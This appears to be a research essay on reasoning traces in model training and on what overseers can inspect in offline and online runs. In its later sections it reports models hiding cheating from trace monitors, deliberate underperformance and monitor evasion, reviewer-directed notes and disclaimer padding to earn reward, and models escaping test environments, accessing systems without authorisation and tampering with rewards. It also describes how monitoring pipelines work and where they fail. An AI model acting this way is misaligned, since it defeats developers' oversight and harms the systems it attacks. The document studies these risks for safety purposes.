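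In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using records of a search algorithm as traces. Models trained on traces from unrelated mazes did about as well as models trained on traces from the right mazes. The unrelated traces couldn't have taught the steps for solving the maze in question, but writing them may have helped in some other way, for instance by giving the network more computation before its answer. These models are far simpler than a pretrained language model, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

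The structure of a reasoning trace must include more than words that signal careful thought. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for its base model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" when it began a new section after a formula lowered its accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another rule, which inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

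Timing seems to matter more. In one of the hybrid's successful solutions, the model wrote "Wait" just after adding 404 and 405, then considered whether it had counted some cases twice. A fixed rule would also interrupt steps that need no checking. Shi and colleagues' training signal, which compares a model's predictions with and without a strategy in its prompt, was similarly concentrated on decisions about how to proceed, with much less on routine wording.

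The first word of a response can also affect accuracy. Every response by the hybrid began with "Alright", the GRPO-trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a well-chosen opening recovers most of the gain. That paper's comparisons include the easier MATH-500 problems, which may explain part of the difference. An opening probably works by leading the model to imitate a style of training text in which careful working usually follows.

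A reader should therefore be cautious about treating a trace as an explanation. The reasons in the trace may not be the ones that produced the answer, and they may be unsound even when the answer is correct. Yue and colleagues' RLVR model produced no valid solution for two of the six hardest AIME problems it answered correctly. A reader can also miss which words matter. In the Qwen Pilot Team's experiments, many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a person but still changed the direction of the rest of the solution.

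The text of a trace does matter, though, since swapping 3% or 4% of the tokens can change the result so much. What a model writes clearly affects what it writes next, but a reader can't tell from the trace alone which parts had that effect.

### Why on-policy training may forget less

When a model learns a new task, its performance on earlier ones often gets worse. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning limits this decline. According to Wei and Kim's summary, on-policy training favours solutions close to the base model, as measured by KL divergence, and these solutions are less likely to interfere with what the model learned earlier.

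The fraction problem shows how this could work. Suppose the model solves it by calling the numerator x in 30% of attempts, solves it by calling the numerator 2k in 1%, and fails in the rest. For any policy π that always answers correctly, the distance from the original policy π₀ is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big) + \log\frac{1}{\pi_0(\text{correct})}$$

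The last term is the same for every policy that is always right, so the divergence is smallest when the model keeps its correct solutions in their old proportions, here about 97% to 3%. That minimum is log(1/0.31), or 1.17. SFT on a dataset that always uses 2k would also produce a policy that is always right, but its divergence would be log(1/0.01), or 4.61.

In practice, reinforcement learning often narrows the range of methods, so it doesn't keep these proportions exactly. SFT on the model's own correct attempts would have the same advantage, because those attempts already occur in the old proportions. This is therefore a reason to prefer data the model wrote itself over data from elsewhere, whatever the training algorithm.

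Measurements of token probabilities fit the argument. In the Qwen Pilot Team's tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, predictions stayed nearly the same at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and more than 98% after a more tightly constrained form of GRPO. SFT changed predictions at many more positions throughout the response. But a model can change at few positions and still lose a skill that depends on them. Online training can also cause forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues' model became worse at mathematics after they trained it online on open-ended requests.

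### When the trace disappears

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from reasoning in writing at all. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions. The example answers included short explanations but no separate reasoning traces, as is common in the datasets that companies use to adapt models. The researchers counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separated from the answer, even if the reasoning was wrong.

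After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B produced no valid traces on chemistry questions, yet their accuracy there had risen to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage. It was clearer on GSM8K, which wasn't part of the fine-tuning. With its default format, Qwen3-8B produced valid traces for 60% of the GSM8K problems and got 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy was only 80%, so it must have been right on only about 53% of the problems without a valid trace. The model could evidently still reason well but did so less often, although the problems without a valid trace may also have been harder.

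The SFT loss can teach a model to skip reasoning when the training examples contain none. Each example with an empty reasoning block raises the probability of closing the block immediately, and examples without the block can teach the model to go straight to the answer. The better format depended on the model. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions when its training data included empty blocks and on none when it didn't, while Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without the blocks.

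One remedy is to leave the empty block out of the loss, so that training doesn't reward the model for skipping its reasoning. In most cases this preserved many more valid traces, and it required no new data. Twist and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini write traces for the chemistry examples. Training on these worked very well for Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B, but left Olmo-3-7B with valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems, mainly because it stopped partway through its reasoning.

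Trace collapse is a problem of mismatched data as much as of offline training. Twist and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning on the same chemistry questions, so their results don't show whether it would have preserved the traces. The evaluations used only 256 questions per test, and the main results are averages of two training runs.

### Confounds that recur

The base model can change the result, as it did in DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning runs on small models. Much of the evidence on tokens and pass@k comes from Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues repeated their token swaps with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 and recovered 86.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but they tested the forced opening and the "Wait" rules only on Qwen3-4B.

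Comparisons between distillation and reinforcement learning usually also change where the training data comes from. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same attempts.

The same number of attempts can take different amounts of compute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO-trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248, so the base model could have made about twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens. The hybrid uses more compute per token because it has to run both models at every step. All three had a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, far below what recent reasoning models use, so the results may not hold for much longer traces.

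Benchmark contamination can distort the evidence on both sides of the pass@k dispute. If a base model saw a problem and its answer in pretraining, it may occasionally reproduce the answer, and pass@k with a large k will count that as ability. If the problem was in the reinforcement learning data, the trained model's score is inflated instead. Zhang and colleagues removed problems from the 2022 and 2023 AIME from their reinforcement learning data, but couldn't remove anything from Qwen's pretraining data. Scores also vary by chance. In repeated runs on the same 120 problems, their base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so a difference of a point or two between methods may be noise.

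## What can overseers check in each kind of training?

In offline training, overseers such as a developer's safety staff or outside auditors can inspect and filter the dataset before the model learns from it. In online training, they can check the tasks and the scoring in advance, but the model writes the text it learns from during the run, far faster than people can read it. They therefore rely on automated monitors, many of which read the model's reasoning traces. Some researchers wanted to make models safer by rewarding sound reasoning, but OpenAI and Anthropic now try to keep traces out of the reward because scoring them could train models to write less honest ones. This choice accounts for part of the scarcity of feedback on reasoning.

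### The case for rewarding sound reasoning

Lightman and colleagues recommended process supervision for safety as well as accuracy. A reward for the final result only approximates what the developer wants, and a model may earn it in ways the developer never intended. Rewarding steps that people endorse makes this less likely and should also produce reasoning that people can follow.

*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, had made the argument more generally. Developers can't measure everything they care about, so they reward results that look good. A more capable system finds more ways to produce results that look good but aren't. If tampering with the measurement is easier than doing the work, training will eventually favour tampering.

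Their alternative is to break a task into steps that people understand. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, list the relevant studies, pick out the randomised trials with a low risk of bias and summarise those. People can demonstrate and judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work. Judging the steps may be the only option for forecasts about the next few decades, because the results would arrive too late to train on.

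Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a whole system on its final score can almost always raise that score. They expected strong pressure to train this way, even though it changes the parts until they no longer do the separate jobs that people understood. Lightman and colleagues hoped that their results would ease this pressure. In their tests, step labels, the safer method, produced a better reward model than outcome labels did. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss called an *alignment tax*, but here the tax appeared to be negative. Lightman and colleagues cautioned that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

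R1-Zero later succeeded with rewards for only final answers and formatting, which made it harder to argue that developers need step rewards for performance. The safety argument for step rewards can still hold, but it requires a judge that can distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that only looks sound. Verifiers often can't do this on competition proofs. A model trained against a weak judge could learn to write persuasive but unsound reasoning, which would be worse for overseers than obviously bad reasoning.

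### The case for keeping traces out of the reward

A trace can reveal that a model intends to cheat. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) reports that as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found cheats that were more complex and harder to detect. According to the paper, the only general remedy so far had been for people to monitor the agents, which is unlikely to work as agents do more and take more complicated actions. A second model that reads the traces can do much of this monitoring instead.

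Baker and colleagues also found that penalising undesirable reasoning can teach a model to conceal it while continuing to misbehave. The traces then look better but no longer give monitors evidence of the misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues (2025) therefore say in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor traces may be fragile. They recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

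Guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 advise that automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI presented this as a recommendation, though Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) reports that the company was already putting the guidelines into practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

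Developers have broken this rule by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that misconfigured software caused a fraction of the company's runs to train on traces, which the company works hard to avoid. One such error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's traces to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

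OpenAI made a similar mistake in some of the runs behind its released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

Even when the rule works, training changes the traces. Rewards for final answers and SFT on stored traces both make some kinds of reasoning more likely, and DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. A language reward doesn't discourage the content that a monitor needs, so it is probably less risky than penalising a model for admitting that it plans to cheat. The risk varies greatly with what the reward discourages, so "don't train on traces" is a cautious rule.

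### Scarcity by choice

A developer that follows the rule can't use step labels on traces as rewards, no matter who provides them, how accurate they are or how little they cost. The labels are still useful for testing monitors, choosing among finished solutions or filtering traces for an SFT dataset, but these uses need far fewer labels than scoring every attempt in an online run.

The rule also allows feedback on the steps of a final answer. If a model reasons privately and then submits a proof, a grader can check every line of the proof without seeing the trace. Labeling time would still be an obstacle under any policy on traces, because each competition proof took 2.5 hours to label.

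The wish to keep reasoning traces useful for monitoring explains only part of the scarcity of human feedback on them. DeepSeek gave up step rewards for practical reasons and didn't mention monitoring. Outsiders also can't tell how many labels OpenAI or Anthropic would buy if monitoring weren't a concern.

### A model that reveals less

Avoiding rewards for traces doesn't guarantee that they stay informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking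 text.

Researchers measure how well a model can control its reasoning traces by giving it a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that used more than 13,000 such tasks. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Forkast reports scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The test conditions may have differed from the earlier study's, but Astra's score is much higher than Sol's.

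A high score shows that a model can reshape its reasoning when told to, which is different from doing so unprompted. OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is less reassuring because monitorability also fell. To the extent that the flags depended on traces, a model that reveals less would receive fewer of them.

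Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. OpenAI used a looped transformer, which runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so the model can do more of its work without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. If they are right, a model's architecture could matter as much to overseers as the reward used to train it.

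### Reading a dataset before training

With a static dataset, overseers can look for problems before any of the text affects the model. Online training gives them other things to inspect, and less time in which to do it:

| Object of inspection | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model learns from | All of it exists in advance | The model writes it during the run |
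| Scoring | Stored labels and filters | Tests and graders, which the model may learn to exploit |
| Environment | Relevant when the data came from agents | Tools, networks and files that the model can affect |
| Remedy for a flaw found late | Remove the bad examples and retrain | Return to a checkpoint from before the flaw had an effect |

People can read a small dataset in full. At 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 250 words a minute, one person could read a thousand average-length traces from DeepSeek's distillation set in roughly 270 hours. Reading all 804,745 samples would take that person more than 100 working years, and checking the reasoning would take much longer.

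For large sets of traces, people can read a random sample. If one trace in 1,000 has a flaw, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If only one in 100,000 has it, the chance is 3%. Software can search the rest for known problems, and a language model can read everything, though it will miss some of what a careful expert would catch.

Careful reading can also be inconclusive. Lightman and colleagues found no clear sign that their models had memorised MATH problems in the solutions they inspected, but they acknowledged that a reader could miss subtle memorisation.

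Static data has the advantage of not changing. If a developer stored a program that passed weak tests by exploiting them as a correct solution, an auditor can find and remove it months later. The auditor can also check the repaired dataset before anyone uses it again.

However, overseers can learn little from a clean dataset about how the trained model will behave. Records from an online run show the model's own attempts, including any cheating it has started to learn. Overseers who have only another model's solutions must test the trained model separately to find out whether it cheats.

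### Traits that inspection can miss

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through text in which people find no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *subliminal learning* in their paper of the same name. In one experiment, they prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the required number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

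The researchers found similar effects with reasoning traces. They fine-tuned a teacher in a way that made it give harmful answers, then had it solve grade-school math problems. They discarded wrong solutions and any traces that a model judge flagged as suspicious. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than students trained on a normal teacher's solutions.

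The effect generally appeared when the teacher and student models came from the same base model or closely matched ones, and usually disappeared when they came from different families. It also required training, since showing a model the same examples in its prompt didn't pass on the trait.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a small change in weights, Δ_T, gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects each output. If the student starts from the original weights and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

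$$\Delta_S = \alpha J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here α is a small positive number. The product can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the change that gave the teacher its trait, and it usually moves partly in the same direction. This holds whether the input is about owls, numbers or algebra. If the starting weights differ, the teacher's change may not have the same effect in the student's network, and the argument fails. The argument also covers only small steps, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after ordinary fine-tuning.

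By this reasoning, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces runs little risk of picking up traits in this way, though it can still copy habits that are visible in the text. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model online, then uses its successful attempts to retrain the original base model. DeepSeek did something similar while making R1. If the online training taught the first model to exploit its tests, the retrained model might pick up that tendency even if the developer removed every visible exploit from the traces. An auditor therefore needs to know what the data contains, which model wrote it and how the developer trained that model.

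### Checking an online run

Before an online run starts, people can inspect its environments, which combine the tasks, the tools and the code that assigns rewards. This is the closest equivalent to auditing a static dataset, and it has become difficult too. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it fixed the flagged environments before using them again. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

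Other problems become visible only during training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also earning reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Because someone spotted the behaviour quickly, Anthropic could go back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and change the environments before continuing. A developer who notices such a habit later has to discard more training.

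Automated monitors do most of the reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages.

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. If they find something suspicious, larger automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the run.

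OpenAI estimates that this system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The first stage doesn't depend on the trace, which could help with models like Astra. OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

People see only a small part of what monitors process. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff review about thirty monitoring summaries a week. Those summaries cover the company's internal coding agents rather than training runs, which produce even more text.

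If a monitor blocks an action and this lowers the model's reward, training may favour actions that the monitor doesn't detect. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in reinforcement learning to avoid creating this incentive.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations where a misconfigured environment had left internet access open. None of this happened during training, but both companies responded by restricting training as well.

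OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

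Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its incidents. To test whether such environments could cause this behaviour, it trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

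This is good evidence that flawed rewards can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence about the incidents, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

By November, OpenAI was pacing development partly through training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The paper also concludes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. An agent learning to use websites would then have to practise on stored or simulated pages, so safer online training may depend more on static material.

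Bu reports that OpenAI's September guidelines would also require someone from another team to write a dissenting report on each safety case, and would let every senior leader who reviews the case veto the training. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents did, so auditors could later read the text of an online run much as they would a static dataset.

Outsiders have begun to get some access to this material. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the company as offering them model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,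 promised in September.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Its tasks include assessing whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.
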